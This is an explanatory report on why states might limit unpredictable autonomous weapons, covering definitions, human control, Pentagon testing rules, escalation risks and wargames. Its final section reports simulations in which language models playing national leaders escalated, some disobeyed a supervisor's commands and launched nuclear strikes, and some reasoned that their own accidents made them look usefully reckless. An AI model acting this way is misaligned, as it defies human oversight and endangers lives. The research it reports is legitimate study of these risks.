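# Why states might jointly limit unpredictable autonomous weapons, and why agreement is hard to reach and keep

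## What are autonomous weapons, and what would restraint mean?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Suppose an air force sends an uncrewed aircraft to destroy a radar behind enemy lines. A pilot on the ground flies it by radio and watches through its camera, but halfway there the enemy jams the link. Depending on what its makers and commanders settled before take-off, the aircraft may abort and fly home, or it may search with its own sensors and attack what it finds. In the second case, it is an autonomous weapon.

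Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades, mostly in narrow roles. Artificial intelligence (AI) has widened those roles and made it more likely that a weapon will do something its own side did not foresee. Every military has reasons to avoid that, and rivals share an interest in avoiding wars that such weapons could start or widen. States build these weapons anyway, and talks in Geneva in November 2026 ended without a commitment to binding rules.

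### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Autonomous weapons are defined by what they do. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes autonomy as something engineers can add to a tank, a ship or an aircraft, so one of two identical-looking machines may count as autonomous while the other does not. Diplomats have taken much the same approach. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS), which works under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), provisionally agreed in its *Rolling text* (2025) to describe such a weapon as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. On 4 September 2026 the group's chair added that the test is what a system can do, whatever purpose its designers had in mind, according to an automatic transcript from the United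 Nations. By that test, the aircraft in the example seems to count even though a pilot steers it whenever the link is working. Despite the word "lethal", the group also counts weapons that destroy objects without killing anyone.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition as long as a person chooses each target. So does software that only advises a commander, for instance by ranking likely targets on a screen. The boundary is less clear in practice, because a tired officer may approve whatever the software recommends, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

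People do part of the selecting even for an autonomous weapon. If a commander sends a missile after a particular tank column, the human has selected the target. If the commander orders the weapon to attack any tank in a valley, the human has set a category and the machine picks targets within it, which makes the weapon autonomous by the chair's account. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, examines two real systems. Operators can launch the Harpy, an Israeli munition, into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a match, or breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Humans compiled the library and fixed how close a match must be. The SPICE-250, a guided weapon also made in Israel,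 has a recognition mode that learns what types of target look like before a strike and then compares them with images from its seeker. The machine makes more of the judgement in this case, because it relies on visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones.

According to an account of the Geneva talks by Anews, a Turkish outlet, some autonomous weapons do not use AI, but AI may make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain.

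Ships and bases have long relied on guns such as the Goalkeeper and the Phalanx, which fire automatically at incoming missiles. By function these are autonomous weapons, and PAX treats them as early examples. But they have caused far less legal and ethical concern. One reason, according to PAX, is that they are static, which restricts where they can do harm. Even when the ship moves, its gun reaches only the air and water close by. Fast incoming missiles also look like little else on a radar. These guns differ from the weapons now in dispute because their crews have a fair idea of what the guns will shoot at.

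### Human control

Human control means that people know enough about a weapon's use, and have enough power over it, to direct and stop the weapon. States dispute how much is enough. The GGE's draft of December 2025, which the group later revised, gives an idea of what control might involve in practice. Those responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate its effects, and should limit what types of target it can attack by itself, where, for how long and how many times. They should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should carry a mechanism that destroys or disables it. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, including by learning while in use.

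States that use the phrase "human control" differ a good deal on what it requires. Türkiye told the group in September 2026 that references to control should not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. A week later, at a meeting to prepare the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia wanted each state to decide the forms and methods of control for itself, while Austria held that humans must always remain in control and warned against many different national interpretations. All three can endorse a sentence containing "human control" without resolving these differences. The campaign group Article 36, as quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, called such terms an "overarching shorthand" that needs specific obligations to give it substance.

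Part of the disagreement is about timing. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), as Sari reports its view, wants people to make that judgement before activation, for every strike the weapon might carry out anywhere in its area and period of operation. Sari objects that there is nothing yet to judge at activation. A human can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but the weapon's sensor only later detects a particular object, which may be a launcher or an ice-cream van. Control depends on prediction under either view. If Sari is right, the operator cannot check each target and has to know beforehand how well the machine will do so. Under the ICRC's approach, people have to anticipate the strikes they are vouching for.

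### Where unpredictability comes from

A weapon is unpredictable if its own commander cannot reliably foresee what it will attack, when, where or with what effect. Every autonomous weapon involves some of that uncertainty. Whoever launches a Harpy does not know which radar it will hit, but expects it to hit either a radar in the chosen area whose signature is in its library, or nothing. Unpredictability is therefore a matter of degree, and the worry is about weapons that act outside the limits their commanders thought they had set.

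Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), writes that AI should be both predictable and understandable, meaning that it should do what people expect, for reasons they can make out. A system can be predictable in some conditions without being understandable. For example, a recognition program may label every test image correctly while nobody knows which features it relies on. Its makers can then predict how it will perform in conditions like those of the test, but they have little basis for predicting how it will perform elsewhere. Holland Michel also asks what level of each quality is appropriate in a given instance of use. That seems the right question, because a weapon that hunts submarines in an empty ocean needs less of both than one that hunts vehicles in a town.

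Unpredictability may start in the machine itself. Engineers give a learning system examples instead of writing out its rules, and it adjusts until its answers fit them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists the resulting problems as opacity, behaviour that shifts with new inputs, and performance that degrades after deployment, and warns that such systems may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. UNIDIR (2021) uses the term "known unknowns" for failures that are bound to happen but that nobody can anticipate. A commander may know that a weapon will sometimes fail without knowing on which mission. CNA (2017), an American defence research organisation, had already listed the "fundamental unpredictability of autonomous systems" among the things that analysts and planners underappreciated.

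The setting can also make a weapon unpredictable, even when the machine works exactly as its designers intended. Snow may cover a road, smoke may hide a marking, or civilians may walk into an area that was empty an hour ago. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon that attacked the bus because of its earlier use would kill civilians. Unlike most engineering problems, war also involves an opponent who is looking for weaknesses. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, a UNIDIR report on software that supports military decisions, Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) note many demonstrations of deliberate attacks that cause significant misclassification by AI systems. Their point applies whether the software advises a person or fires a missile.

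Autonomous weapons can also behave unpredictably when they interact with other machines. A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate among themselves. Each robot responds to its neighbours, so the group may behave in ways that no single robot's programming would suggest. UNIDIR (2020) observes that this collective behaviour affects how humans can command and control the swarm, and found few studies of how to manage it. A military can rehearse with its own swarm, but not against an enemy system it has never seen. Persi Paoli and colleagues expect unintended interactions between systems in the complex surroundings where militaries will use them.

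A weapon can be unpredictable to the enemy, as commanders have always wanted, and still be predictable to its own side. Programmers can have a drone vary its route at random so that the enemy cannot lie in wait, while its commander still knows the area it will search and the things it may attack. An enemy can also predict a weapon better than its owner can, if the enemy has worked out that a certain decoy draws the weapon's fire. A limit on weapons that are unpredictable to their own side therefore need not deprive a military of surprise, although a rule requiring it to reveal how its weapons choose targets might.

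### What states could hold back from

Restraint is a state's choice not to develop a weapon, field it (put it into service with operational forces) or use it, or to do so only within limits. A state can exercise restraint at several stages. In the case of the aircraft with the jammed link, a government could decline to research software that finds targets. It could do the research but not build the aircraft. It could build some but not field them. Or it could field them but allow autonomous attack only in certain conditions, such as against warships on the open sea. The later the stage, the more of the capability the state keeps, and the faster it can reverse its restraint.

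Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, sort earlier agreements by what they restrict. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty is meant to restrict access to the underlying technology. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions prohibit developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons, but don't restrict the underlying technology. Some treaties cap the number of weapons, and others only regulate their use in war. They think a ban on all military applications of AI is probably infeasible, because the technology is widely available and has many civilian uses, but they see more room for rules on particular uses. The GGE's draft of December 2025 also focuses on use. It prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects in attack as the laws of war require. It prohibits manufacture and stockpiling only for weapons that cannot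 be used lawfully, and even then it lets states keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures.

Restraint can take several forms, whatever stage it applies to. A treaty legally binds its parties, while a political declaration is a public commitment without legal force. Customary law grows out of what states do over time. Restraint may also be tacit, with each side holding back because the other does, without a written agreement. A state can also act alone through unilateral policy, as the United States does with Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Such a policy is quick to adopt but doesn't bind rivals, which is a serious weakness if the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by arming whatever the other does. Scharre and Lamberth count arms control as successful only when it restrains what states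 do, so by their standard an unwritten understanding that states keep is worth more than a treaty they break.

Hotlines, notifications and shared procedures are confidence-building measures. They lower the risk that one state misreads another, but do not limit the weapons themselves.

### Whose restraint, and in what forum

A major power is a state whose choices alone change the military balance for most other states. The United States, China and Russia are clearly major powers. Other states are minor powers, though they may still matter a great deal to their neighbours. A few hundred cheap autonomous drones, for example, could decide a border war without altering much elsewhere. How many states an agreement needs depends partly on this distribution of power and partly on the weapon, since limiting a weapon that many states can obtain requires many signatories. Scharre and Lamberth point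 out that agreement is easier when a few states hold most of the military power, or when only a few can make the weapon, as with long-range ballistic missiles.

The main forum for discussing autonomous weapons is the CCW, which restricts or prohibits conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its 128 states parties (Italian Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026) include the major military powers. They decide by consensus, which means a proposal is adopted only if no state party objects. This rule covers procedure as well as substance, so one state can block a meeting before it reaches the subject. In November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers, so the annual meeting went ahead informally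 (Varella, 2024). Ireland has complained that consensus gives "the power of veto to a small number of states" (Human Rights Watch, 2021).

Consensus shapes the wording of agreements too. The experts worked on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was, so any delegation could block the whole text until the last evening. Austria said afterwards that a few delegations had brought many changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. Human Rights Watch (2022) has urged states to negotiate elsewhere and decide by majority vote. A majority can adopt a stricter treaty, but it cannot make outvoted states join. When a meeting adopts a text by consensus, no major power in the room has objected to it, and this is the main reason governments that want strong rules have put up with the procedure for so long.

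## Why would a military want limits on weapons it cannot predict?

A military has practical reasons to want predictable weapons, whatever it thinks about the ethics of letting machines kill. Suppose an army sends a radar-hunting munition like the Harpy to circle over a valley for two hours. Half an hour later, an allied unit drives into the valley with a radar of the same make as the enemy's. The munition detects the matching signal and dives, killing allied soldiers even though nothing has malfunctioned. The enemy's radar is still running, so pilots who were counting on its destruction fly into range of enemy missiles. The officer who launched the munition knew what signal it would attack and where it would search, but did not foresee that an allied radar would match.

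An enemy may also cause such a mistake on purpose, as the US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. American forces depend on other countries for bases and permission to fly over their territory, and they could lose both if an autonomous weapon killed a host country's civilians. Gallego argued that this makes an adversary more likely to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. He cited no case of this happening, and asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the possibility. An enemy that captures one weapon intact may also learn how to manipulate others like it.

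Commanders also have a personal stake. Under the laws of war and their own side's rules of engagement, they are responsible for what their weapons do, and they cannot pass that responsibility to a machine. An officer who launches a weapon without knowing what it will attack may have to answer for a strike that nobody chose.

Political leaders may lose some control over how far a war escalates. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war. A ship's captain can interpret that order when a foreign patrol boat does something nobody planned for, and can even set it aside if it no longer makes sense. An autonomous vessel follows its programming, so a government that sends one into contested waters has partly decided its response before it knows what will happen. AI has become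 much better at handling loosely worded instructions since CNAS wrote that even the most advanced AI could not understand such broad guidance. But leaders would still need to know beforehand how the machine will interpret their orders.

### What militaries require of their own weapons

The Pentagon's rules show one military acting on these concerns. It first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest revision. Under that version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), designers must build weapons that leave the people in charge of them "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive doesn't define which levels are appropriate, but it is much more specific about testing:

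- Tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures.
- The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for further input.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, see what state the system is in and deactivate its functions.
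- Before fielding, tests must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

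Some autonomous weapons skip this senior review. The main exemption is for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects, which seems to include guns like the Phalanx. Weapons that only engage targets an operator has selected are also exempt, because the directive classes them as semi-autonomous. Whether a weapon needs review therefore depends largely on its classification, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely conflate the categories, which can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, though the waiver clause does not mention the separate testing requirements.

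Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the directive's revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive calls on the services to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", rather than to zero, while still meeting the mission's objectives.

These rules may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an updated directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to a Washington Post report relayed by RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"). Gallego fears that the update will compress testing, but Horowitz told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the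 memorandum. Some members of Congress want to write parts of the testing rules into law and require incident reports, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A statute would be harder to loosen than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself.

Other states have adopted similar language, though usually with less detail. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles call for clear human responsibility. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a study group at Harvard, finds that Britain in 2022 and India in 2024 set out principles much like the American ones, which include reliability and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. China had no formal principles of this kind, but it affirmed safety and control in the use of military AI in a position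 paper at the United Nations. The Harvard group warns that, despite these similarities, the four governments are likely to put words like "reliability" into practice quite differently. A statement of principles is weak evidence anyway, since it doesn't show which weapons a military has delayed or turned down.

Russia's position is known mainly from its diplomacy, in which it has asked to decide for itself what forms human control should take. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which also draws on the Washington Post, reports that in September 2026 Russian and American diplomats had the requirements that weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably" removed from the experts' text in Geneva, along with a provision for humans to verify targets selected by AI. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes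 that the text still treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with international law.

A government can want predictable weapons and also want to judge for itself how predictable they need to be. This may explain the deletion, which looks odd for the United States, at least, because its own directive requires weapons to function as anticipated. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that both countries prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

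### Which costs call for an agreement

If an unpredictable weapon hurts only its user, a state can reasonably prefer to limit it without a treaty. An army that fears its drones will kill its own soldiers can test them for longer, restrict where they fly or leave them in storage, and it needs no promise from its enemy to do so. A state's own interest in predictable weapons justifies an agreement only if the weapons also harm others or if competition pushes states into risks they would otherwise refuse.

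Suppose a weapon has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious error on each mission, and an error does 400 points of harm to its user and 1,000 to everyone else. The user's expected loss is 4 points a mission, and everyone else's is 10. If the weapon's benefit to its user is 6 points a mission, the user gains by fielding it, even though the total expected loss of 14 is more than twice the benefit. If the benefit is only 3 points, the user will reject the weapon without any treaty. Now suppose a rival fields a similar weapon, and going without one becomes so dangerous that the benefit rises from 3 points to 6. The user will now accept an error rate it used to refuse, and the rival may do the same for the same reason.

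The main costs fall on different parties:

| Cost | Who bears it | What the user can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Its own soldiers die or an operation fails | The user | Test more, narrow the weapon's task or not field it |
| The enemy deceives or captures the weapon | The user, while the enemy gains | The same |
| The weapon kills a host country's civilians or hits neutral ships | Bystanders, and the user if it loses bases or support | The same, but it may count only its own losses |
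| The war starts or widens although no government chose it | Both sides, and often bystanders | Control its own weapons, but not its rival's |

The risk that autonomous weapons will be fooled is a poor basis for agreement because each side wants its rival's weapons to be easy to fool. If a cheap decoy draws the fire of a rival's drones, a state would rather the rival never fixed the problem, and it would not want a treaty that required the rival to make its drones harder to fool.

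Bystanders have a clear interest in limits, but they can't impose them. Countries that host American bases have some influence because they could withdraw access if their civilians were harmed, which is the threat that worries Gallego. A country with no such access to withdraw, or one in the path of someone else's war, has much less to bargain with.

The best reason for rivals to negotiate is the risk of inadvertent escalation, where a war starts or widens although no government chose it. Each state remains exposed to mistakes by the other's weapons, however carefully it tests its own. Each can therefore offer to reduce a risk that the other cannot reduce alone. This shared interest is narrower than the general wish for weapons that work, and a treaty based on it would focus on the places and targets where a mistake could start or widen a war.

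### Would militaries really hold back?

Armed forces already accept accidents when they expect an advantage in return. CNAS describes two competing dangers, that a military will adopt a useful technology too slowly or an immature one too quickly. It thinks militaries arguably treat safety as secondary when they weigh accidents against falling behind, partly because accidents are routine even in training. Recent American policy on defences against drones fits this description. In a September 2026 memorandum, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using these defences, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials are to grant interim approval when testing points to low or manageable risk. This can be reasonable, since soldiers may die waiting for a perfect defence.

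Militaries can accept more failures when weapons are cheap, but they still have reason to want predictable ones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans a command whose mission includes "winning the cost exchange". A force that sends hundreds of inexpensive drones can accept losing many of them to mistakes. But a cheap drone can kill a friendly soldier or hit a neutral ship just as an expensive one can. Tolerating accidents is also different from tolerating unpredictability, because a commander can plan around a drone that crashes on one flight in twenty, but not around one whose failures might be anything from a crash to an attack on an ally. Militaries will still choose their own level of acceptable risk, and they have little reason to set it low when other people bear the harm.

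Better testing might reduce the problem. The Harvard group considers it plausible that AI will reduce misidentification of targets, and notes that engineers have designed some systems to pause an attack when they detect civilians. The leaders of Project Agincourt, the Pentagon effort to set up the new command, want to choose which systems to buy in quantity based on "competitions, exercises and combat performance", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Such testing could well work for narrow tasks in familiar surroundings. If it did, a military would have less to fear from its own weapons and less reason to limit them.

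Reliability is harder to maintain against an enemy, however. Tests cover only the tricks that testers have seen or thought of, and opponents invent new ones, which is presumably why the Pentagon requires quick reprogramming and fresh reviews. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on some of these weapons, says in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* that predictability becomes a weakness when autonomous weapons fight each other. A commander can easily understand a drone that follows a few clear rules, but the enemy can learn those rules too. If the drone improvises, it is harder to exploit but also harder for its own side to predict. Random routes help somewhat, but they don't solve the problem if the drone has to invent its tactics during the fight. CNAS also expects that even AI systems that function properly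 could make crises harder to control, so perfect reliability would not remove all the risks between rivals.

A government that is losing a war, or is reckless, may welcome the risk. If defeat is close, a weapon that might save the army is attractive even if it will probably fail, because failure would leave the government little worse off. Some leaders might even hope that a wider war would bring in allies or frighten the enemy into a settlement. CNAS observes that the pressure to rush new technology has historically been greatest just before and during wars. It cites Germany, which during the Second World War moved money from proven technologies into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war.

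Even a desperate government doesn't want its weapons to kill its own troops, so it still has reasons to make them predictable enough to avoid that. But it may stop caring about harm to everyone else, which an agreement would have to prevent. CNAS notes that restraint frequently collapsed in past wars even when both sides had wanted it. The objection about desperate governments has less force in peacetime, when governments don't yet know which of them would be losing and each has reason to fear a desperate opponent with unpredictable weapons.

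## How could autonomous weapons widen a war that neither side wants?

Suppose two rival states claim the same reef, and each patrols the waters around it with small armed boats that carry no crew. Neither government wants to fight over the reef, and each has tested its boats carefully. One night, a northern boat swerves to avoid a drifting net, which leaves it heading straight for a southern boat 600 metres away. What follows takes less than a minute:

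1. The southern boat has a rule for craft that approach fast at short range. It switches on the radar that aims its gun, so as to be ready if the approach turns out to be an attack.
2. The northern boat detects this radar. Its designers assumed that a boat aiming its gun is about to fire, so the northern boat starts jamming.
3. The jamming also cuts the southern boat's link to its operators. Under its rules, jamming at close range counts as an attack, and it fires.
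4. The other boats in both patrols have instructions to defend their group. They join in, and a stray missile hits a crewed coastguard ship a few kilometres away.

When duty officers in the two capitals get their first reports, nine boats have sunk and four sailors are dead.

Nothing malfunctioned, and the officers who approved each rule could defend it. But the rules were dangerous in combination, and neither side could have tested the combination without knowing the other's rules. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes the same danger for swarms that face each other at close range in a crisis. The software would have to react in a split second to signs of an attack, and a false sign, such as a glint of sunlight that resembles a rocket flame, could start the shooting.

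Each government then has to work out what the other meant. Southern records show a northern boat charging and jamming, while northern records show a gun radar followed by gunfire. Both records are accurate, and each makes the other side look like the attacker. CNAS points out that a government may not be able to tell whether the other side's autonomous system fired by accident or because that side's leaders wanted to send a signal. The same doubt can arise about a human captain, but his own government can at least ask him why he fired. Leaders might clear up the confusion over a hotline if they have one and believe what they hear.

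The two governments may also struggle to stop the fighting, because boats that have lost their communications link can't receive an order to cease fire. Some could go on attacking after both sides have agreed to stop. CNAS compares this to the Battle of New Orleans in the War of 1812, which armies fought after the peace treaty was signed, because news travelled slowly.

During the Cold War, people had time to catch false alarms. Altmann and Sauer recall that American and Soviet warning systems reported nuclear attacks that weren't happening, once because of sunlight reflected off clouds and once because someone had loaded a training tape. Officers double-checked and found the errors. They had 10 to 30 minutes if the supposed attack was by ballistic missile, and hours if it was by bomber.

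### Why the order is hard to program

When a patrol is ordered to defend a claim to disputed waters without starting a war, the two aims conflict as soon as a rival challenges it. A captain can balance them on the spot, but a programmer of autonomous patrol boats has to do it beforehand by setting numerical limits on how close and how fast a foreign boat may approach, and how many warnings it gets before the patrol boats fire. If the limits are too strict, the patrol boats will fire at fishermen and sailors who steer badly, but if they are too loose, the rival will learn that it can push the patrol aside.

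A captain also uses information that never reaches a boat's sensors. He may know that the two foreign ministers are meeting tomorrow, or that the same foreign boat charged at him last week and turned away. Programmers can add rules for such cases, but as CNAS observes, commanders can't anticipate every situation their forces will meet. CNAS also notes that merely crossing into another state's territory, even without using a weapon, can raise tensions and inflame public opinion.

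The limits are harder to set because real attacks are rare. Suppose 1 close approach in 10,000 is a real attack, and the software recognises every real attack but also mistakes 1 harmless approach in 1,000 for one. Over 10,000 approaches, it would raise about 11 alarms, and about 10 of them would be false. More training might help, but machine learning usually needs many examples, and CNAS warns that these may not exist for rare events.

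### Why speed can reward striking first

Fast weapons could also start a war by making both governments afraid to wait. Strategists use the term crisis stability for the degree to which the two sides' forces avoid giving either government a strong reason to attack first in a crisis. Altmann and Sauer take their definition from a 1985 report on nuclear weapons by an American congressional office, but the idea applies to other forces too.

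Suppose a government would lose 100 points in a war if its rival struck first, but only 60 if it struck first itself. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 times the probability that the rival will attack, so it does better by striking first only if that probability is above 60%. Then suppose both sides acquire autonomous swarms that can destroy much of an unprepared force in the opening minutes, so that the side that strikes first loses only 30 points. The threshold for striking first falls to 30%. The government also knows that its rival has made the same calculation, which is a reason to think an attack is more likely than before. A government that strikes for this reason chooses to do so, so this isn't inadvertent escalation in the strict sense, even though both governments would have preferred peace.

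Altmann and Sauer give three reasons why swarms might have this effect: swarms put no soldiers at risk, can be cheap, and are hard to defend against because they can attack from many directions at once. They don't think any one of these would change much without the others. They also worry about swarms that attack the antennas and sensors of a nuclear force, or that help to find submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Even if an attacker had little confidence that such a strike would succeed, the possibility of one could make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous.

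Altmann and Sauer, who favour a ban, argued from reasoning and Cold War experience at a time when, in their view, such weapons were not yet operational. They accept that the escalation they describe requires both sides to have autonomous weapons. Swarms may also make a first strike less attractive in one respect. A navy that spreads its firepower over 500 cheap boats has less to lose in the opening minutes than one that depends on two aircraft carriers. The net effect probably depends on whether swarms prove better at destroying other forces or at surviving.

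### Evidence from markets and a wargame

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a worry about "flash wars", a name that echoes the "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange on 6 May 2010, when share indices and the shares of important companies collapsed. Altmann and Sauer write that computerised high-frequency trading played an essential role in the crash. Safeguards called circuit breakers then suspended the fast trading and prevented further damage.

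Altmann and Sauer also describe a smaller case that is easier to follow. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers were using programs to set their prices, and within weeks the price of an out-of-print biology textbook reached $23.7 million. Very simple rules can produce such a result. If one program always sets its price 1% below the second program's, and the second always sets its price 25% above the first's, the price rises by about 24% each round. A $50 book would pass $23 million after about 61 rounds, with both programs working as their owners intended. Nobody bought the textbook, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in.

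These cases show that programs with different owners can drive each other to results that no owner wanted, but not how often weapons would do the same. Trading programs interact constantly, whereas armed patrols meet less often, and weapon designers have stronger reasons for caution. But the comparison also understates one danger. An exchange has an authority that can halt everyone's trading, and Altmann and Sauer point out that international politics has no such authority.

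RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame on military escalation for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues. It was set in a future East Asian crisis in which China, the United States and its allies all had large numbers of autonomous systems. According to a move-by-move account by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, China left many battlefield decisions to AI, while Japan and the United States kept people in charge of decisions and mostly sent machines to the front.

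In the wargame, China's AI ordered one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed. China then used submarines and drones to keep Japanese merchant ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship sank. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets, which withdrew after some damage and casualties. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

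RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In the foundation's account, misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much. China may have seen little risk in attacking uncrewed targets, but its opponents found the attacks unacceptable. The players who decided to sink the crewed submarine were on the side that kept people in charge. The game shows a believable route to a wider war, but it doesn't show how likely that route is, and other players might have chosen differently. RAND calls the report exploratory.

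### Experiments with language models

Researchers have also had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders in a crisis. These simulations are mainly relevant to the advice that governments might take from language models, and to any future weapon that uses one to interpret its orders. They don't test fielded weapons such as the Harpy, which attacks radars and makes no political judgments.

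In a 2024 experiment, Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented nations, while another model worked out the consequences of their decisions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that all five escalated at the start by a statistically significant amount, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to later researchers, the models could be more aggressive than the experts and made different choices when details of the scenario changed.

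Those models are now old, but newer ones have given similar results. According to Fujimoto and Benz, Xu and colleagues tested 12 models in 2025 and found that some disobeyed a supervisor's commands and carried out nuclear strikes. Models with stronger reasoning were no safer than the others.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for limited use against military targets, were used in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. When one side made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear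 weapon, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Payne's simulation also included accidents, which makes the study more relevant to autonomous weapons. It occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model, so the move looked deliberate to the opponent. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Three moves in the tournament reached all-out nuclear war, and two of them were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes in the other, and the accident rule raised both to the maximum. An accident is much more dangerous when both sides have already escalated close to all-out war. Some models' reasoning also described their own accidents as useful, because an opponent might now think them reckless.

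The very high rate of nuclear use partly reflects the rules of the game. Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial, with fictional states and conditions for victory, and every game produced a winner. Deadlines also seem to have made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

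Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a much simpler design. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. Most of these choices were threats. Gemini chose actual use most often, in only 1.9% of its answers.

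The gap between 1.9% and Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of games that long would include it at least once. The rest of the gap may come from differences in study design, since Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice questions didn't involve an opponent who retaliated or a game to win.

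Jensen and colleagues asked language models every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. If a weapon relied on a language model to interpret loosely worded orders, a commander who couldn't count on the same interpretation twice would have an unpredictable weapon. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness, which a weapon's designers could reduce, but that wouldn't help with changes in the wording. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), by Touchent, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English.

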